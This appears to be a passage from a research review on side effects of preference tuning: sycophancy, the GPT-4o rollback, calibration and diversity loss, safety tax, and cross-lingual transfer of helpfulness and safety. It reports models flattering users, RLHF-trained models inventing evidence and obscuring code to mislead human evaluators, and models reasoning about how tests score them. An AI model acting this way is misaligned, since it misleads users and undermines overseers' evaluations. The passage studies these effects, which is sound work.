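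The researchers checked this with prompts in which a user had made a mistake. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Optimization thus amplifies whichever preference the reward model learned from the data.

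To fix this, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with a false claim. They prove that a penalty of the right size changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing any rise in sycophancy. They have not tested the method in training, and it needs a detector that can reliably tell agreement from neutrality.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous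 version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It published no experiment testing each change separately, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause. They fit a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. Someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it.

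OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released it. A trial that measures users' approval is a poor check for sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to produce answers that users approve of. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would let behavioral problems block a launch even when trial results were good.

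### Which stage of training is responsible

Sycophancy can also arise before preference tuning. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026).

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage of training. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of those four increases were in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The table gives the percentage of its answers that were sycophantic:

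| What the user does | Base | SFT | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes a correct answer | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| States an opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Asks for advice or a moral judgement | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The jump in agreement with opinions at the end of training came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which does not use human approval. But preference-tuned models wrote much of the SFT data, so human preferences may have had an indirect influence that this study could not detect.

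*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found a much larger effect in the same model. DPO raised the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers from 12% to 32%. When the researchers trained it only on the pairs from a large and a tiny model, but marked the tiny model's answers as preferred, the rate was 0.6%. The data contained no explicit examples of sycophancy, but the large model was about 22 times as sycophantic as the tiny one, and DPO apparently passed on that difference. This is strong evidence that the choice of data matters, and developers could avoid the problem by measuring sycophancy in the models that write their training answers.

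The two studies' results conflict partly because their tests differed. The DPO study used multiple-choice questions that all its models could answer, while Yang and colleagues used written answers to mathematical and medical questions, followed by increasingly forceful rebuttals. Olmo 3's rate before preference tuning was 12% on one test and 60.5% on the other.

Yao and colleagues explain more of the conflict by separating two behaviors: following a claim placed before the question, and giving up an answer after the user objects. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, reading the probability of each answer letter directly. Claims placed before the question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B, already swayed the base models, and the order of influence among different sources was almost the same in base and tuned models. After an objection, base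 models mostly gave up 20% or fewer of their correct answers, while released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had been least certain of. When the user named another answer, several tuned models switched even on the questions where they had been most certain.

This would explain why studies of opinions in a prompt found sycophancy in base models while studies of conversation attributed it to tuning, but not why Yang and colleagues' base models gave in so often. Base models have had no training in conversation, so the researcher's setup may affect the result. The pattern after pretraining also differed between model families. Tülu 3 gave in most after SFT and less after DPO, while OLMo 2 gave in more after every stage.

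### How common it is now, and its effect on decisions

Agreement is often the right response, and a test that ignores this will overstate sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) classified users' claims by whether they deserved agreement. For three datasets of human comparisons, they also calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, but 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

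For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People therefore don't always prefer unwarranted agreement, and developers can reduce this preference by choosing different raters, prompts and instructions. Sycophancy can also increase after training. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

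Newer models still favour the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 opening messages, each leaning one way on a decision, to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's preferred option than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

They also had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money. A chatbot of roughly average sycophancy gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected it to push them apart. Participants apparently allowed for the slant and still learned something. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had no significant effect on the gap, and participants found it slightly less useful.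 Most of the tasks were short economic decisions, so the results are weak evidence about the anger and impulsive behavior that OpenAI described.

### Wrong answers that persuade

A model can also earn approval by making its mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks with 7-billion-parameter models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

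The researchers tried two reward models for reading. One had learned from judgements of the same task, made without a time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had typically written only two or three simple tests. In all three setups, RLHF barely improved correctness, but people approved more answers:

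| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Rise in wrong answers approved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, same task | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 18.3 |

The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the comparison covers the same questions. After RLHF, the reading model invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

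In this case of over-optimization, the human evaluators are wrong as well as the reward. More judgements from the same people would not solve the problem, because they would keep making the same mistakes. Any reward based on what judges can check carries this risk, which is smaller when they can check more thoroughly. The study used small models and tight time limits, and an evaluator with an hour or better tests would catch more errors.

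Detecting the problem from a model's internal signals didn't work either. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on their own models. They call for more research on helping human evaluators.

### Firmer and less varied answers

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. Pretraining encourages calibration because the next-token loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each token follows, but training on a reward does not. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With β at 0.5, the best policy raises A to 95%, whether or not such answers are right 95% of the time.

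Yao and colleagues cite several reports, including OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, that tuning worsens base models' calibration on multiple-choice questions. In their own experiments, tuning made the typical log-odds gap between a model's top two answers 2 to 20 times as large. On a broad test of knowledge, released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1, well above their accuracy. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. The researchers measured confidence rather than calibration, but a large rise in confidence without a similar rise in accuracy would normally make calibration worse. In the two model families they could follow stage by stage, SFT also increased confidence, so optimizing a reward is not the only cause.

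A model can seem less sycophantic than it is because it is confident in its answers. Suppose two models each choose between two answers, and one favours the right answer by 1 in log-odds (a probability of 73%) and the other by 4 (98%). If a user's wrong suggestion lowers each lead by 2, the less confident model drops to 27% and changes its answer, while the more confident one drops to 88% and does not. A test that counts changed answers would rate the more confident model as less sycophantic, although the suggestion shifted the log-odds equally in both. The more confident model would also be harder to correct when it was wrong.

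The same arithmetic reduces variety when many answers would do. Imagine four poems that a base model is equally likely to write, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7:

| β | Poem 1 | Poem 2 | Poem 3 | Poem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

InstructGPT set β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to 0.02. Real training only approximates the best policy, but it pushes the model towards outputs with higher rewards, and the small differences in reward may only reflect a quirk of the reward model. If several developers used the same reward model, their models would also tend to write the same poem.

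The objective itself causes this loss unless good answers have exactly equal rewards. The size of the loss depends on the method as well as the data. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues as evidence that the choice of training algorithm affects both the diversity of a model's output and how well it generalizes. GLM-5's developers used answers by human experts to counter formulaic prose, which addresses the data but not the loss caused by the objective.

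### Reasoning lost to safety tuning

InstructGPT lost some of its ability to read and translate during reinforcement learning, and safety tuning can have a similar cost for models that reason before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes a trade-off in two steps. Training a model to reason made it better at reasoning but less safe, and safety tuning afterwards restored its safety at the cost of some reasoning ability. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the loss relative to the model just before safety tuning:

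safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

By this definition, a model that improves or stays the same has no tax, even if it might have improved more without the safety data.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets, greater safety came with a greater loss of general ability. The survey calls some loss inevitable. It says that model merging, which combines the parameters of different models, did best in a comparison of remedies but still left a slight loss.

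The longer run of reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 raised its scores in both competition mathematics and safety, so a trade-off between the two is not inevitable. However, the run did not isolate the effect of safety data.

The size of the tax also depends on how developers tune for safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better balance, and describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* proposes supervised training on reasoning about safety, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on moderately difficult examples. If such choices change the size of the tax, at least part of it comes from the data and method rather than from safety itself.

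### Reasoning about the training itself

Some models write about how a test or training task might score them. OpenAI calls this metagaming. For example, a model may correctly identify a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction. By the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, this reasoning was so elaborate in some scenarios that OpenAI's researchers found it hard to tell whether the model believed it was in a test.

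The examples come from hypothetical scenarios. They show that such reasoning occurs, but not how often it changes what a model does for users. They also do not show that preference data causes it, since the training in question aimed at capabilities. But if a model does act on a guess about the scoring, its rate of harmful responses may be higher or lower in a test than in ordinary use.

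## Following instructions in languages with little tuning data

InstructGPT's French story about a frog showed that a model tuned almost entirely on English can follow a request in another language. Ouyang and colleagues found this encouraging because having people supervise a model on every task would cost too much. But they noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages, and they did not measure how often it followed such requests or how often it replied in English. The tuning data also included French, so the story doesn't show what happens in a language missing from that data. Later researchers ran controlled experiments on this cross-lingual transfer, in which a behavior trained in one language appears in another.

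### Tuning in English, testing in other languages

In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from two multilingual base models. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and pretraining text in 46 languages, and mT5 had 13 billion parameters and text in 101. The researchers tuned both on research datasets rewritten as instructions, using three collections:

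| Collection | Language of the examples | Language of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| P3 | English | English |
| xP3 | 46 languages (39% English) | English |
| xP3mt | 46 languages (39% English) | English and machine translations |

They then tested the models on kinds of task that were not in the tuning data. BLOOM had scored roughly at the level of guessing when completing sentences in languages other than English, and tuning on English alone raised that score by more than half. Tuning on 46 languages worked better still, even for tasks in English. However, the 46-language collection also contained more kinds of task, so the extra languages may not account for all of the further improvement.

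In most of these tests, the material was in another language but the instruction was in English. Translating the instruction too made the task much harder. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores 33%, the version of BLOOM tuned on xP3 was over 12 percentage points less accurate with human-translated instructions than with English ones. Adding machine-translated instructions to the tuning data recovered roughly four of those points but lowered accuracy with English instructions by about as much.

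The drop mattered most in languages that BLOOM's developers had not meant to include in pretraining, such as Thai, which made up about 0.006% of a sample of the pretraining text. In these languages, the tuned model averaged 46% with English instructions but 36%, little better than guessing, with machine-translated ones. Poor translations may explain some of the drop, but the model could evidently apply English instructions to text in languages that were rare in its pretraining data, even when it could not follow instructions written in those languages.

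These tests were also multiple-choice. Software picked the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the model did not have to write anything.

### A few dozen examples in other languages

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, tested open-ended answers. They used PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They took 4,640 English examples, including LIMA's 1,000, and machine-translated them into 11 languages, among them Spanish, Chinese, Estonian and Swahili. For each of the 12 languages, they tuned one model on the full set in that language and used it as the standard for comparison. A larger PaLM 2 model judged answers to 617 instructions:

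score = share of wins + ½ × share of ties

A score of 50% therefore means that a model did as well in a language as one tuned entirely on that language.

Tuning in any single language taught the model to follow instructions in the others to some extent. Tuning on English gave the highest average score. Tuning on Hindi gave the lowest, but that model still scored over 30% in 9 of the 11 other languages. The researchers then replaced about 40 of the English examples with examples in the 11 other languages, three to four per language, and scores in those languages rose substantially. In a second experiment, they added a similarly small number of examples in only five languages besides English, and scores also rose in six languages with no tuning examples. When the researchers added languages one at a time, the average score in languages left out of tuning approached 50% at three or four languages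 and then stopped rising.

A model tuned on examples spread evenly over all 12 languages also matched or beat the single-language models in 8 of them, despite having a twelfth as many examples in each language. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, similarly used translations of Alpaca and found that tuning one model on several languages was at least as good as tuning a separate model for each with the same amount of computation.

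LIMA's results suggest why so few examples might be enough. If a model can already write Finnish, it mainly has to learn that a request calls for an answer, and it may learn from a handful of examples in different languages that this holds in any language. This explanation only works for languages that the model learned in pretraining, and Shaham and colleagues chose theirs from the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data. The single-language models they used for comparison were also a fairly lenient standard, because they had learned from machine translations instead of text by native speakers, but native speakers of Spanish, Russian and Hebrew rated those models' answers highly.

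### Replies in the wrong language

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured how often models reply in the wrong language, the other behavior that InstructGPT's developers had noticed. Their term for it, language confusion, also covers switching language for a few lines or inserting a foreign word. Their benchmark has 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. Some prompts implicitly call for a reply in the language they are written in, while others ask in English for a reply in another language. Software identifies the language of each line, and a response passes only if every line is in the right one.

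The researchers compared base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama models and of the Command models made by Cohere, their own employer. The table gives average pass rates for requests in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
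| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

Both tuned Llama models failed on every Korean prompt. The base models had high pass rates but were not necessarily more useful. Command R's base model, for example, often translated a request instead of answering it.

Marchisio and colleagues suspected that Meta had tuned the Llama models mostly on English. To test the effect of such tuning, they tuned Command R's base model in different ways. The "multilingual" SFT data was still 90% English, while half of the "multilingual" preference data was in other languages.

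| Tuning | Replies in the language of the request | Of those, free of stray foreign words | Obeys an English request to reply in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| English SFT | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| English SFT and preference tuning | 74.3% | 90.9% | 85.7% |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% |
| Multilingual SFT and preference tuning | 98.9% | 93.4% | 89.4% |

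English-only tuning made the model reply in the wrong language more often, but having 10% of the data in other languages nearly eliminated the problem. Preference tuning increased the number of responses with stray words in both cases. English data worked about as well as multilingual data for explicit requests such as "Reply in French", probably because the requests are themselves in English. Replying to Korean in Korean is an unwritten rule, which a model can't learn from examples whose answers are all in English.

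English-only tuning can't be the whole explanation, because it lowered Command R's score by only about 12 points, while the Llama models nearly always failed in these six languages. Pretraining probably matters too. Shaham and colleagues checked 240 replies from PaLM 2 models that were each tuned on a single language other than the prompt's, and 239 were in the language of the prompt. They suspect this is because PaLM 2's pretraining was more multilingual than Llama's. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) also describes the problem as particularly common in models centered on English. Developers can fix it, though. Llama 3.1, the next version, passed 99% of the time across all 15 languages when the request was in the language of the expected reply.

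Generation settings and examples in the prompt can also help a model stay in the right language. A switch of language begins at a single token, and Marchisio and colleagues found nine such points in 15 Chinese responses from Command R. At those points the model was choosing among 3.6 likely tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Less random sampling therefore reduces the risk. About 97% of responses had no stray words from another language when the model always took the most probable token, compared with fewer than 87% when it sampled from its unadjusted probabilities. Giving the base model five worked examples, none in the language of the request, raised the share of replies in the right language from 86% to 99%.

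Reducing randomness in sampling does not always prevent language confusion. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested the newer model Qwen3-8B on prompts meant to trigger confusion. At 57% of the points where the output switched languages, the wrong-language token was the most probable one, so always choosing the top token would not have prevented those errors. But a token in the right language was among the three most probable 99% of the time. The paper therefore proposes blocking tokens from unwanted languages, without changing the model's parameters.

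Language confusion can also distort other results. Shaham and colleagues cite evidence from Chen and colleagues that LLM judges often ignore whether an answer is in the right language, even when told to check. A model can then get a high score for helpfulness in Korean by answering in a language that many Korean speakers can't read.

### Reusing preferences from another language

Preference data is scarcer than example answers in most languages, so Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tried training a reward model in one language and using it in another. For summarization they had between about 7,700 and 14,000 human ratings in each of six languages: English, German, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. The language model had already learned to summarize in the target language from example summaries. Human judges compared its summaries before and after reinforcement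 learning, and preferred the later ones this often:

| Language of the reward model | English summaries | Spanish summaries |
|---|---|---|
| English | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| German | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| Russian | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Turkish | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 66.2% | 64.7% |

Every reward model helped, and those trained in another language often did better than the one trained in the target language. With 250 summaries per pair of languages, a difference of a few points could be chance, but LLM judges also found cases where a foreign reward model did better. Wu and colleagues suggest that foreign reward models are harder to exploit. If a Spanish reward model has learned to favor certain Spanish words, a model writing Spanish can easily raise its score by using them, but a model writing English would rarely use them.

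The results for conversation were less consistent. When an English reward model picked the best of 64 Spanish replies, people preferred its choice to an ordinary reply only 52% of the time, while an LLM judge preferred it 65% of the time. The human figure is based on just 100 comparisons. The conversational reward models may also have relied partly on superficial features. The English one predicted human preferences correctly 68% of the time in English and Spanish and 76% in Russian, but a simple rule based on length was right 66%, 68% and 71% of the time, respectively. Length is easy to recognize in any language, so a reward model that relies on it would transfer well even if it captured little about the content of the replies.

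*M-RewardBench* (2024) tested a wider range of reward models in 23 languages and found that they performed significantly differently in English than in other languages. The models did better in languages with more resources and when the test's translations were better. A reward model can score a clear summary highly and still fail to detect a dangerous instruction, so how well these models detect harm in other languages is a separate question.

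Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, varied the languages of the preference data. They started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that Cohere had instruction-tuned in 23 languages but not preference-tuned. One training set had 50,000 English prompts, and another divided the same number among English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the tuned model's answers with the original's. In languages without preference data, the tuned model won up to 46.3% of comparisons after English-only training and up to 54.9% after training in five languages. Because the judge could declare ties, a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. The researchers concluded that even English-only training helped other languages.

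With DPO, training on all 23 languages instead of only English, with the same number of prompts, raised the average win rate from 43.3% to 47.0%. A form of reinforcement learning that scores answers the model generates during training did better overall, and beat DPO by up to 8.3 points in languages without preference data.

Part of this success may come from how the researchers built the pairs. For languages other than English, a multilingual model wrote one answer directly in the language, and the other was a machine translation of an English answer. The reward model ranked the translation lower 91% of the time, so training also taught the model to avoid text that reads like a translation. Earlier projects had translated existing English pairs and got poor results.

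### When transfer works

Transfer seems to depend most on how much of the target language was in a model's pretraining data. BLOOM's tuned version did better on two of the tests in languages such as English, French and Spanish, each of which made up over 10% of its pretraining text. But the tuning data had nearly the same mix of languages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of tuning. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that combining Luxembourgish with a high-resource language often worked better than using Luxembourgish alone, but warns that transfer can fail when a model has been trained on too little of a language to develop the abilities it needs. It argues for using transfer together with data in the language itself.

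The language that supplies the tuning data matters less. Shaham and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.22) between a language's share of the pretraining data and how well tuning in that language transferred to others. Similarity between languages did not predict transfer either. In a test with seven Slavic languages, tuning in Croatian or Czech helped Russian more than tuning in Serbian did, even though Serbian and Russian share an alphabet. Wu and colleagues checked their results against a database of grammatical and other language features and found no reliable predictor. Both studies covered few languages, nearly all with plenty of text, so similarity could still matter where a model has little text to learn from.

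Transfer also depends on the type of task. A good summary has much the same qualities in German as in Turkish, but Wu and colleagues expect less transfer when the right answer depends on culture. The tests rarely covered such cases. Dang and colleagues, for example, used a prompt set whose creators had avoided cultural and geographic references. What counts as an insult or a threat often depends on such references, so the transfer of helpfulness is weak evidence that safety will transfer.

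## Harmful output before and after tuning, by language

Researchers need to give a model the same inputs in several languages, before and after tuning, to find out whether safety transfers between languages as readily as helpfulness does. The few studies that have done this cover toxic continuations and responses to harmful requests, and the results differ between the two. Tuning usually made toxic continuations rarer across languages, even when all the training data was in English. It also lowered the rate of harmful responses to harmful requests, but by much less in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

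### Toxic continuations

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built the largest of these tests, *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. They collected web documents, cut each in half and used the first half as a prompt for a model to continue. They took equal numbers of documents from four levels of toxicity, so the prompts are far more toxic than ordinary web text. In nine languages, toxic pages were so rare that the researchers added machine translations, which make up about a sixth of the full set.

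The study tested 62 models on 5,000 prompts per language, with ten continuations per prompt. Perspective, the classifier also used in the InstructGPT tests, scored each continuation for toxicity. Base models had an average score of 0.281. Instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models both scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower, with almost no difference between the two groups.

Those averages compare different sets of models, so pairs of a base model and its own tuned version are better evidence:

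| Base model and tuned version | Languages | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | English, French, German, Spanish | 0.271 | 0.093 |
| | Italian | 0.256 | 0.101 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | English, French, German, Spanish | 0.273 | 0.184 |
| | Italian | 0.237 | 0.197 |
| StableLM 2 (1.6 billion) | English, French, German, Spanish | 0.303 | 0.173 |
| | Dutch, Italian, Portuguese | 0.269 | 0.171 |
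| Swallow (7 billion) | Japanese | 0.311 | 0.159 |
| OpenHathi and Airavata (7 billion) | Hindi | 0.328 | 0.186 |
| MPT (7 billion) | English | 0.285 | 0.287 |

Llama 2 improved the most. In the first four languages, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation (a score of 0.5 or more) fell from 48.1% to 0.7%. Swallow's average toxicity halved, but the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in ten fell only from 52.0% to 45.4%.

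MPT was as toxic after instruction tuning as before. Jain and colleagues also tested a set of older Llama models whose developers had used different preference-tuning methods on the same data. All scored between 0.27 and 0.29 in English, about as high as the average base model. The researchers suggest that the preference data may matter more than the method, which would fit the small effect of HH-RLHF on toxicity in Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju's experiments.

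Before tuning, Llama 2 and Mistral were less toxic in Italian than in the other four languages, and after tuning they were slightly more toxic in Italian than in the others. A fixed bias in Perspective can't easily explain this reversal, because it scored the text from before and after tuning in the same way. It may still give some languages higher toxicity scores than they deserve, and earlier research found it biased against German. The gap after tuning is only about 0.01, and Italian has plenty of training text.

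GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.197 in the languages with the most resources, 0.207 in a middle group and 0.216 in the group with the fewest. Even the last group leaves out languages with very little text, because Perspective doesn't support them. Jain and colleagues had no base version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to test, so they could not tell whether tuning had caused the difference.

### Detoxifying a model with English data alone

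Most of those models were tuned on large, varied datasets, often with unknown amounts of text in each language. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, isolated the effect of English data about toxicity. They ran DPO on six base models using 24,576 English prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation marked as preferred and a toxic one marked as rejected. They then tested the models in 17 languages, with about 1,000 prompts per language that professionals had translated or written to provoke toxic text. They generated 25 short continuations for each prompt.

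The table gives averages over the 17 languages. "Toxic output" is the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text was to another language model, so a higher number usually means less fluent writing. The last column measures variety as the share of two-word sequences that were distinct.

| Model | Toxic output | Perplexity | Distinct sequences |
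|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% to 3.9% | 18.7 to 23.7 | 0.825 to 0.807 |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% to 6.3% | 18.6 to 25.4 | 0.816 to 0.819 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% to 14.5% | 19.1 to 21.6 | 0.810 to 0.812 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% to 21.4% | 14.3 to 17.0 | 0.801 to 0.756 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% to 20.1% | 16.3 to 19.9 | 0.803 to 0.743 |
| Aya 23 (8 billion) | 56.8% to 23.2% | 15.8 to 18.3 | 0.781 to 0.660 |

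Toxic output fell by more than half in every model, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose pretraining data is mostly English. The two smallest models improved most. Li, Yong and Bach think this is because they trained all the parameters in those two, but less than 2% of the parameters in the others. Since the smallest models were also the ones trained in full, we can't tell from the table alone how much size and training method each contributed.

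All six models became less fluent by this measure, and four produced less varied text. Larger training steps removed more toxicity but made fluency worse. The researchers found little other damage. The larger BLOOM's scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, in Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese, all changed by less than one percentage point.

The benefit varied by language. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which are among the languages with the least text in its pretraining data. The test could cover only languages that Perspective supports, and the researchers did not check separately for culture-specific insults.

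### Harmful requests to Llama 2

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, ran a before-and-after comparison for harmful requests, including some in languages with very little text. Their high-resource group was English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. The low-resource group was Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. They machine-translated English requests into each language, translated the model's responses back into English, and had GPT-4 sort the responses into three classes. A "harmful" response engages with the request and supplies harmful content, a "harmless" one recognizes the problem and refuses, and an "irrelevant" one does neither. From these they calculated two rates:

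harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all responses

They compared the base version of Llama 2, at 7 billion parameters, with Meta's official chat model and with two versions that they tuned themselves:

| Version | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
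| Base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Multilingual SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Multilingual SFT, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Official chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

The harmful rate was lower after tuning in both groups. But the base model's rates were only 3 points apart, and the chat model's were 21 points apart. Tuning helped both groups and also created most of the gap between them. (The paper lists reductions of 23.0, 14.4 and 44.8 points for the three tuned versions in high-resource languages, but its own before-and-after rates give 20.0, 11.4 and 41.8.)

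The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant responses, which were most of what the base model wrote. Multiplying each language's harmful rate by its following rate shows how the responses to all requests changed:

| Version and languages | Harmful | Refused | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, high-resource | 25% | 8% | 67% |
| Chat, high-resource | 32% | 58% | 9% |
| Base, low-resource | 20% | 5% | 75% |
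| Chat, low-resource | 21% | 16% | 63% |

The chat model gave harmful answers to a slightly larger share of harmful requests than the base model did. In high-resource languages, tuning mostly replaced irrelevant text with refusals, but it also turned some irrelevant text into harmful answers. In low-resource languages, nearly two-thirds of the responses were still irrelevant after tuning.

The harmful rate is better for judging whether a model refuses the requests it can follow, and the share of all requests that get a harmful answer is better for judging how much harmful text it produces. That share will rise if a model improves at Hausa without learning to refuse in Hausa.

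The absolute harmful rates are doubtful. The chat model's rate in English was 30%, surprisingly high for a model family known for refusing harmless questions, and the researchers could not afford a high-quality human check of the results. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy because any mistakes by GPT-4 would have affected every version.

### Equal data, unequal results

Meta did not disclose which languages it used for the chat model's safety data, so a shortage of Hausa examples might explain the model's results. Shen and colleagues tested this by doing their own tuning on machine translations of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which gave every language the same amount of tuning data. The gap still appeared, with SFT lowering the harmful rate by 20.0 points in high-resource languages and by 9.8 in low-resource ones.

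Reinforcement learning then raised the SFT model's harmful rate by 8.6 points in high-resource languages and 7.4 points in low-resource ones, which reversed three-quarters of the earlier improvement in the low-resource group. The reward model was one likely cause. It picked the better of two responses 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. An extra training technique raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%.

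The reward model can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning also did harm in languages where the reward model was better than chance. The judgements in HH-RLHF were already noisy, and machine translation would have added more noise, probably most of it in the low-resource languages. The quality of the examples therefore varied across languages, even though each language had the same number.

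Training on a single language helped even less. SFT on English halved the harmful rate in English, from 86% to 43%, but the average for Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French fell only from 75% to 71%, and the average for low-resource languages rose by about one percentage point. SFT on Kamba barely changed the rate in Kamba, which rose from 74% to 75%.

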